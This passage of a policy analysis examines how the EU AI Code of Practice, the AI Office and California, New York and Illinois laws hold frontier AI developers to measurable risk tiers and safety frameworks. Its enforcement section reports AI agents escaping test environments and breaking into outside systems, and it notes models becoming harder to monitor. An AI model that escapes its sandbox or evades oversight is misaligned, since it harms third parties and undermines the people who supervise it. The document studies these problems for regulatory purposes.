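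The word "measurable" should rule out a tier that consists only of a phrase such as Google DeepMind's "heightened risk of severe harm". The Code's glossary does not define the word, so it is less clear what else it rules out. A percentage on a fixed test is plainly measurable, but a company might argue that a rating by its own panel of experts is too.

For each risk with tiers, the framework must also include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee" having a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on forecasts made jointly with others, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. Unlike most of the framework's other contents, these estimates can turn out to be wrong. If a company forecasts that it will reach a tier in 2028 and reaches it in 2026, the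 AI Office has a reason to ask whether the company's safeguards were ready, though the Code does not make an inaccurate forecast a breach.

### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Before releasing a model, the company does a full assessment. It identifies the risks, writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm, gathers outside information, and tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. Then, under Measure 3.4, it estimates "the probability and severity of harm" for each risk.

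OpenAI's framework gave a severity but no probability, so it would not be a complete estimate by that standard. But Measure 3.4 does not require numbers. Its examples include a single label such as "moderate", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high", and a grid of percentages and euros. A company can therefore state a probability by writing "unlikely", even if its staff would disagree about whether the word means one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

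Next the company compares its findings with its acceptance criteria, which are the tiers and its explanation of how it uses them. It must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed some of its abilities, or people find ways around the safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk.

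Measure 4.2 then allows the company to go on developing, selling or using the model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". If they aren't, or soon won't be, the company must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the release or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again before proceeding. This duty is firmer than the wording in xAI's policy, "may temporarily fully shut down".

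Under Measure 4.1, the signatory determines whether a risk is acceptable, using criteria it has written itself. The Code requires the company to justify those criteria but sets no maximum level of risk. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator accepts no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. He concedes that regulators would struggle to set such figures for every AI risk while the field is so young.

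The Code is more specific about security. A company must choose a "Security Goal" defining the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include groups comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. However, a model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. As open models improve, the exemption covers stronger models, much as a marginal-risk clause would.

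### Reports and revisions

The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report contains a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also contains all relevant test results, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder for the company to leave out alarming examples.

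The company normally gives the AI Office the report by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it immediately gives its reasons for proceeding. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines the original justification.

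A company can change its framework at any time. Each new version needs a number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", and the company must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving it. The company must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model. Part of the review covers adherence, including "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence to the Framework", and the company must make a plan to fix whatever could cause further lapses.

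A company that follows these rules has to record where it broke its own commitments, which outsiders could not list from public documents. The rule on notifying the AI Office covers the framework and its updates but does not mention the yearly assessment that contains this record, so the regulator would probably have to ask for it. The public gets less, because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". CSET criticises this as a serious limit on public scrutiny.

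### A biological tier, from vague to compliant

An invented example shows how far the Code takes a company. Suppose its first draft reads:

> Tier 2: The model gives meaningful help to people seeking biological weapons. The company will respond with enhanced safeguards.

This isn't measurable, because the company has not explained what counts as meaningful help. It could start by naming an ability:

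> Tier 2: The model can guide someone with a biology degree, but no experience working with viruses, through producing a known dangerous virus.

Now there is a capability, but still no way of telling whether a model has it. Nobody is going to hand a graduate the ingredients and wait. The company needs a substitute it can measure, and it also needs a safety margin, a description of safeguards and a forecast:

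> The company will treat a model as having reached tier 2 if, with its safeguards switched off, it scores 50% or more on Test V, a set of 300 questions about faults in virus experiments. The company believes the ability itself appears at about 60%, which leaves a safety margin of ten points. Before releasing a tier 2 model, the company will check the identity of users who ask about dangerous biology, filter the model's answers and strengthen the protection of its weights. It considers the risk acceptable once these safeguards are in place. The company's best model scores 38%. If scores keep rising as they did last year, the company expects to reach tier 2 between March and October 2027.

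The tier would probably satisfy the Code if it included a written justification for these choices. An inspector could rerun Test V, see whether the identity checks exist and compare the forecast with what happened.

Suppose the next model scores 47%. The inspector can confirm the score and that the model is below tier 2, but not that the model is safe to release without the extra safeguards. The ability might appear at 45%, or Test V might measure book knowledge that is little use in a laboratory. More skilful testers might have got 52% out of the same model, and the Code gives no figure for how wide the margin should be. The inspector could call the company's reasoning weak, but would have no official number to cite instead.

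A rival could use the same test and set its threshold at 70%. If both companies justified their choices, both could comply, and a model scoring 55% would need extra safeguards at only one of them.

The safeguards are specified even more loosely. A filter that stopped only half of all dangerous requests would satisfy the wording of the tier. Another part of the Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against attack, so an inspector could object to a weak filter, but that requirement doesn't set a passing threshold either. Under the four tests, the company's trigger is determinate, but the duty it triggers is partly discretionary.

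METR ran into similar problems when it wrote a template for companies to adapt, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Its tier for chemical and biological weapons covers models that significantly help non-experts cause more than 100 deaths. To make this measurable, METR pointed to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had decided as a precaution that they might have reached a similar threshold. A new model that does as well as these on biological benchmarks is presumed to be in the tier. This avoids inventing a percentage, but it relies on three companies' judgements of their own products.

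On safeguards, METR's example goes further than the Code requires. It has the company verify that thousands of hours of attempted attacks have not found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards in general. But METR also warned that it does not always describe how to measure its tiers, and its section on manipulation opens with a note that a measurable tier should be defined.

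### What changed between March and July 2025

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, appeared in March 2025 and was nearly complete. The final text is stricter in some places and less strict in others.

| Subject | March draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of a tier | Capabilities, tendencies, harmful outcomes, scenarios, expected harm or risk estimates | Capabilities, with other measures optional |
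| Tier that every company must include | One at which it considers the risk unacceptable, particularly without safeguards | One that the model has not reached |
| Safeguards for each tier | As much detail as the science allows | "High-level description" |
| Outside checks before release | Risk assessments, including model evaluations, with exemptions | Model evaluations, with exemptions |
| Publication, where necessary | The framework, and Model Reports or summaries of them, with redactions | Summaries of both, with removals |
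| Yearly question about adherence | Will the company follow its framework over the next 12 months? | When and why did it fail to, and what must it do to keep to it? |

The change to the compulsory tier weakens the commitment. Under the March draft, a company had to name a level of danger it considered unacceptable, at least without safeguards. Now it can name a level that its model hasn't reached, and explain separately how it uses its tiers to decide what is acceptable. The company still has to stop if it finds a risk unacceptable, but it doesn't have to specify in its framework a single tier at which that happens.

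The final adherence rule covers more than the March draft's but weakens reporting to the AI Office. Under the March draft, a company would have reported past lapses for a particular model when it updated that model's report, which went to the AI Office. The final version asks for lapses across the whole framework, with reasons and a plan for avoiding more. Companies now report them in the yearly assessment, however, and the final text dropped a March rule that companies send such assessments to the AI Office within five business days.

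The drafters had removed some of the most checkable wording before March. The second draft, from December 2024, would have put every company's tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", which would have prevented the 50% and 70% lines in the biological example from meaning different things. The drafters removed this requirement because it contradicted letting companies define tiers in different ways. They also dropped numerical performance indicators, several of them because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could hit the number without achieving its purpose. This is a drawback of checkable rules, and it is close to Kaplan's complaint about a limit on perplexity.

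The publication requirement was also weakened in stages. The second draft required companies to publish redacted frameworks and Model Reports or their equivalent. The third required this only where necessary, to match the Act more closely, and the final text replaced these documents with summaries. Companies had also complained that there were too few competent external evaluators, so the March draft included a grace period until November 2025. The final Code still requires independent external evaluators, subject to exemptions.

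### Does fixing the criteria early tie a company's hands?

The main argument for tiers is that they make a company decide how much risk to accept before it has a product to sell. By the time a model is ready, the company has spent the money and probably told customers what to expect, so it will be tempted to explain away a worrying result. CSET argues that criteria set in advance stop companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. Papadatos makes the same case, calling the tiers a form of pre-commitment.

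The final text supports a weaker version of this claim. The March draft had companies compare each model with "pre-defined" criteria, but the corresponding commitment in the final Code omits that word. A framework must be in place two weeks before release, but by then a company usually knows how its model has scored. The Code does not clearly forbid a company whose model scored 55% from then raising a tier from 50% to 60%. A company that follows the rules would, however, have to leave a dated explanation of the change for the AI Office. That should discourage the crudest changes, since somebody would have to sign off a reason other than the model's score.

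Critics of precise tiers argue that nobody yet knows where the boundaries between tiers should go. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society that heard evidence on both sides, and finds the science of AI risk management immature. For some risks, numerical estimates have "unacceptably large error bars". Capability tests show only the minimum a model can do, since better prompting might bring out more, and they can miss danger in a model whose abilities are very uneven.

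Caputo and colleagues also prefer nearly the reverse of the Code's order. When the data allow it, they would define tiers by the probability and severity of harm. A company might accept a 1% chance of serious harm, for instance, but not a 5% chance. If such estimates are impossible, they would use concrete scenarios, and they would use capabilities only if scenarios fail too. The Code requires capabilities and makes the other two optional. This makes a tier easier to check, but a test score is a less direct measure of the harm people are worried about.

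Even so, Caputo and colleagues favour starting now, partly because trying to write tiers shows what researchers still need to find out. That seems right for tiers that a company can openly correct as evidence comes in. An undefined "severe" is no more accurate than a badly chosen 50%, and it is much harder to correct because nobody can show that it was wrong. The risk is that a company or its regulator may come to treat the 50% as a finding about safety when it began as a guess. Caputo and colleagues also consider who sets acceptable levels a political question, which better science would not settle.

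Precise tiers are more premature for some risks than for others. Cyberattacks happen constantly, organisations already report them, and AI will probably cause small incidents before large ones, so a company can compare its tiers with events and adjust them. Caputo and colleagues consider cyber risk a promising area for numerical estimates. They find the severity of losing control of an AI system much harder to estimate, because the possible outcomes vary widely. The Code requires measurable capability tiers for both risks. The chapter's chairs wanted the Commission to review the text regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

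## How the European AI Office checks developers against the Code

Companies' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but the Code had no enforcer for its first year because the AI Office could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026. Until then, the Office depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered to let the Commission use its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model, but had not obtained access.

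### From a request to a fine

The Act now gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, four main powers, which it would normally use in order of severity. In the invented example from earlier, a company treats a model as dangerous once it scores 50% on Test V, a set of questions about faults in virus experiments. Its new model scored 47%, and the company released it without extra safeguards.

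Under Article 91, the Office can request documents and information. According to an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' analyses, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers. The Office could ask the invented company for its test logs and its reasons for believing that the dangerous ability appears at about 60%.

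If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel is a body of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the Office's testers got the invented company's model to score more than 50%, the model would exceed the threshold the company set.

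Testing a frontier model also requires a secure place to run it. The Decoder reports that when journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect any model it received, a spokesperson gave no specifics. By September the Commission was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can hold talks with the company first, and if the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision. This could turn vague wording into a checkable duty. The invented company promised to filter its model's answers without specifying how well the filter must work. In talks, it might offer a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests on an agreed test, and the Commission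 could then make that figure binding.

Finally, the Commission can fine a company for intentionally or negligently breaching its duties, giving misleading answers, or obstructing an evaluation. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would therefore risk a fine of up to €600 million.

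The Office has few staff for this work. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and that its first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

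### The first requests

The Commission first requested information under Article 91 in the last week of August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late because two news outlets had reported the requests by 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, wrote that weekend. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests, but did not name them or their home countries, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). A spokesman had already told Borak (2026), a reporter for the news service MLex, that the companies were in the US, Europe and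 Asia.

Most of these companies probably received questions only about copyright and training data. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55. In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen confirmed that these additional questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. The Commission left others out because it had already been in close dialogue with them, so a company's absence from the list would not mean the Office was satisfied with it.

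Virkkunen described four subjects:

- how companies protect their models, physically and against hacking, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them
- how much access they give to external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

A company can answer all of these by describing its procedures. Nothing in Virkkunen's account suggests that the Commission asked companies to justify where they had set their risk tiers, the decision on which the Code leaves them the most freedom.

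The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, companies are legally required to supply information the Commission formally requests, but the Commission must send a further request before it can fine a company for not replying.

### Agents that escaped from tests

Incidents that summer soon gave the Office more specific questions to ask. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* recounts that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In mid-October Euronews reported that the Commission considered the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and had sent them requests. These requests covered the same subjects as the August letters,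 so they may be the same letters.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the new questions were needed because the Commission lacked an overall picture of incidents and had learned of some from the press, although the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She also said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. In those cases, a reporting duty can't give the regulator the evidence, because the developer doesn't have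 it. The Office can also learn of problems in other ways, including through a secure whistleblower channel it opened around the start of enforcement.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a breach or a fine.

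It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some legal experts think this exemption protects the two companies. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, replied that the Office will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

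Article 55 gives the second argument some support, because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the Commission wins on this point, it will still have to show that the companies' assessments and safeguards fell short. The Act contains no figure for how secure a test environment must be, so the companies' own frameworks would be an obvious place to look for a standard.

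### How vague terms gain content after publication

The Office has begun to explain how it interprets some of the Code's looser provisions, though it has not changed the text. It does this partly in the Signatory Taskforce, where it meets the companies that signed the Code. In March 2026 the Taskforce discussed forecasts of when models will reach new risk tiers. On 17 July it discussed marginal-risk clauses, which tie a company's safeguards to what its competitors do.

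The Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German article based on the Office's summary of 3 August, describes the conditions as strict requirements for evidence and procedure. It adds that pointing to a competitor is not enough, and that the Office has not yet settled on a method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe.

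"Exceptional" is open to interpretation, and a company could argue that fierce competition qualifies. But the Office's position puts the burden of proof on the company. A developer that lowered its safeguards without evidence about its rival's model would now have a weak case, even if its own framework allowed the change.

At the same July meeting, the Office explained how companies can use analysis of how people use a model after release to help assess systemic risk. Less than six weeks later, in August, the Commission formally asked companies how they monitor use. The two events may be unconnected, but a company that had treated the July discussion as a hint about enforcement would have been better prepared for the Commission's questions.

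The most detailed interpretation is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026. It covers Commitment 8 of the Code, on who in a company is responsible for risk. Measure 8.1 requires a company to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a board committee could oversee the risk, the head of research could own it, a chief risk officer could support and monitor the work, and an auditor could provide the assurance.

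The October report sets out what a company should do to satisfy this measure, beyond producing an organisation chart. It draws on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law, the purpose of the measure and good practice in other safety-critical industries. From these it derives priorities for the whole commitment and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

None of these documents binds a company the way the Act does. The Code is voluntary, and a summary of a Taskforce meeting records the Office's view without amending the Code. The October report offers an interpretation and recommendations, so a company that skips an item on the checklist has not broken the law for that reason alone. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Companies still have good reason to follow the Office's interpretations, because the Office decides whom to question and can ask a company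 why it departed from them.

### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act requires companies with very capable models to have outside experts test those models. But the detailed rules on outside testing are in the Code, so a company that hasn't signed it, such as Meta, could argue that it complies with Article 55 in another way.

The chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies.

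The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks for the relevant risk, apart from negligible differences. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing chatbot would probably qualify. An inspector can check the benchmark scores, but the other conditions depend largely on what the company foresees and knows.

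A company can also go ahead without outside tests if it searched early for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company could make the search fail by offering evaluators too little time or money, so the Code requires it to justify the exemption in its Model Report. The AI Office can then ask whom the company approached and on what terms.

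Both the main rule and the second exemption depend on who counts as qualified and independent. A company that decides this for itself can hire a friendly evaluator or reject every candidate. The Office has therefore proposed a system for scoring evaluators, which it presented to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the field where the risk arises, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and managerial independence.

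Financial independence may be the hardest of these to score, because the developers whose models need testing are likely to be the evaluators' main customers. A strict standard could also backfire, because a company can more easily claim that it found no qualified evaluator if few of them pass. The Office published its report on the workshop on 21 October and describes the contents as its current views, which may change as the field develops. Even so, an inspector could cite a published score against a company that called its evaluator "adequately qualified".

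### Enforcing definitions that developers wrote

Critics argue that greater access will not be enough, because the Office has to judge companies by the companies' own criteria. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, describes the Office as "enforcing against definitions it has little power over" and says these definitions are hard to compare. The Code requires companies to justify some of their choices, such as when a risk is acceptable, but lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification. For many other choices, it does not require companies to disclose that they made a judgement.

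One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's abilities. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks, so it was unclear whether it could have done them. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes and disclosed that it had done so. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the model's abilities rather than missing a dangerous one, but a reader could easily take it for a technical detail. A developer that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for the same behaviour, and might stay below a threshold as a result.

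In another example, OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Even with more evaluators to measure the loss of reliability, testing could not establish how much loss is acceptable.

Martino Lena proposes that the Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such choices, to be added when the Code is next revised. Each company would record what it decided at every point and on what principles. The Office would not tell companies what to decide, but it could compare their decisions and question companies whose decisions consistently differ from the rest. The taxonomy would restore some of the comparability lost when the Code's drafters dropped a common scale for tiers.

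The criticism is fair about tiers, but it understates the Office's other powers. The Office can run its own tests under Article 92 and make a company's commitments binding under Article 93, although it has not announced doing either. Companies could also fill a taxonomy with stock phrases, just as they can with the justifications the Code already requires, and the Office would still need a reason to reject them.

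Others want the regulator to rely less on what companies tell it. An open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and the computing power used in training. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena.

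These proposals address different parts of the problem. An EU team inside a company could confirm the company's test scores, but couldn't tell whether the company had set its thresholds at the right level. With a taxonomy, the Office could see when two companies had set different thresholds on the same test, and ask both to justify them.

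## US laws that hold developers to their own published policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Each developer chooses most of its own commitments, and the state can sue it for breaking them. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act's duties apply to a company regardless of what its framework contains.

### What SB 53 requires

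The law covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of them must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It has to describe how the company approaches:

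- national, international and industry standards
- thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- safeguards, and how the company reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively itself
- assessments by third parties
- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased model weights
- safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

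The rule on internal use covers models that the EU Code leaves out.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, but neither specifies a probability.

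*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a company to review its framework at least once a year. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't set a standard for the justification or specify which version binds the company during those 30 days, when outsiders may still be reading the old one.

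No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for breaking its framework, publishing a deficient one, failing to report an incident or making a forbidden statement. Only California's attorney general can bring the case.

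### How the law can reward vague drafting

The legislature declared that the public needed "standardized, and objective reporting" from developers, but the statute standardises only the topics they must report on. A company must describe its thresholds, and the thresholds need not be measurable. By contrast, when the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's own definitions of who is covered, it must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

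Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, both fall under SB 53. In its framework, Alder promises not to release a model that scores 50% or more on a fixed biology test until a filter stops at least 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests. Birch promises "appropriate safeguards" for models with "significant biological capabilities".

Each company builds a model that scores 55%, with a filter that stops 960 of the 1,000 requests. Both release their models and announce that they followed their frameworks. The danger to the public is the same, but the attorney general has a much stronger case against Alder. Two test results are enough to prove Alder's breach, and its announcement was also false. To win against Birch, the state would have to persuade a court that 55% was "significant" and that stopping 96% of requests was not "appropriate". Birch would bring experts to argue the opposite, and would have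 a decent argument that its announcement was reasonable and made in good faith.

If the attorney general had a 90% chance of winning against Alder and a 20% chance against Birch, the expected cost of a single maximum fine would be $900,000 for Alder and $200,000 for Birch. Alder could be the only company at fault even if it were the safer one. A filter that stopped 989 requests would put Alder in breach, while Birch might be able to defend one that stopped 800.

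Alder's lawyers would probably suggest Birch's wording for the next version. Alder could also keep a numerical requirement but lower it. If it cut the requirement from 990 to 950 before releasing the model, it would not have broken its promise. SB 53 would allow the change, but Alder would have to publish it and a justification within 30 days.

### Reasons to be precise anyway

The fines are too small to explain much of how a large company drafts its policy. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of revenue for even the smallest "large" company, far below the EU's maximum of 3%. Alder would save only $700,000 in expected fines by copying Birch, although the embarrassment and legal costs of a provable breach might matter more.

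Vague wording also carries a risk it did not carry when frameworks were voluntary. Birch alone used to decide what "appropriate" meant. Now a court could decide, and the attorney general could point to Alder's 99% as evidence of what a careful company does. Birch cannot know in advance whether 96% will be enough, whereas Alder knows that it is safe at 99%. Kaplow's argument that rules are cheaper to apply than standards favours Alder here, and a cautious company might commit to a number to get that certainty.

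Birch's staff could weaken its defence. SB 53 protects employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks when they report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An email in which Birch's safety team called the filter inadequate would be strong evidence of what the company understood "appropriate" to mean.

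A company cannot leave thresholds out altogether, because they are on the list of required subjects. For each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Readers of Birch's summary might learn about the 55% score, but the company decides how much detail to include and can redact trade secrets.

The ban on misleading statements also covers what a company says outside its framework. If Birch advertised that its filter stopped 99% of dangerous requests, the attorney general could check that claim against the test results, even if the framework was loosely worded. A company can avoid this problem by saying less, so the ban does more to deter misleading claims than to encourage precise ones.

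Customers could demand more than the law requires. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the new disclosures and audits will reshape contracts between AI companies and the businesses that buy from them. A bank choosing between Alder and Birch might want Alder's figures written into its contract, or it might care only about price.

The EU Code puts the most direct pressure on Birch, because it requires signatories to define measurable tiers. If a developer used one framework everywhere, California law would also hold it to those tiers. But a developer can write separate documents for different laws, and the Code requires it to publish at most a summary.

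### How California's audit requirement disappeared

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Their safety protocols would also have had to state compliance requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell readily whether the company had followed them. Birch's "appropriate safeguards" would probably not have met that standard.

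Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. He argued that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

A July 2025 draft of SB 53 brought back audits and would have required them annually from 2030. The final version, which dates from Assembly amendments of 5 September, does not require them (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). A company must now describe its approach to using third parties, but it could write that it uses them "where appropriate" and report that it used none for a particular model.

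### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the act closer to SB 53, and the two laws now have the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

The amendments seem to have removed the law's most useful clause on wording. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, written before they passed, lists a duty to state compliance requirements specifically enough "to allow ready determination of whether requirements were followed". SB 1047 used nearly the same language. A November guide to the final law, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), instead describes a framework that must address much the same subjects as California's.

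New York's regulators may be able to recover some of that precision. The act gives rulemaking authority to DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. Reviewers who read Alder's and Birch's documents side by side would at least notice the difference, and DIGIT could try to write a rule about it.

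Accounts of New York's audit requirement conflict, but the final law probably does not require annual audits. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. The National Law Review's guide does not list an audit among the act's main requirements, and several law firms call Illinois the first state to require annual audits.

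Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, it requires large developers to have an independent third party check every year whether they comply with their own frameworks. Developers will publish redacted summaries and send the full reports to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2028 |
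| Normal deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work.

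TechNet has a point, but developers control much of the problem. An auditor could check Alder's promise by reading two test results, and would need to make a subjective determination only if a company wrote its promise the way Birch did. If audits of vague frameworks prove slow, expensive or embarrassing, the Illinois law will give developers a reason to write clearer ones. But an undemanding auditor could accept Birch's account of what was appropriate, because under the law the auditor judges only whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework was any good.

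In May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of all three states' laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. The main bill before it was the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. It would also require large developers to publish and follow a framework, but the government would set minimum requirements for the content. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue them. They could require thresholds to be measurable, although the bill does not make this mandatory.

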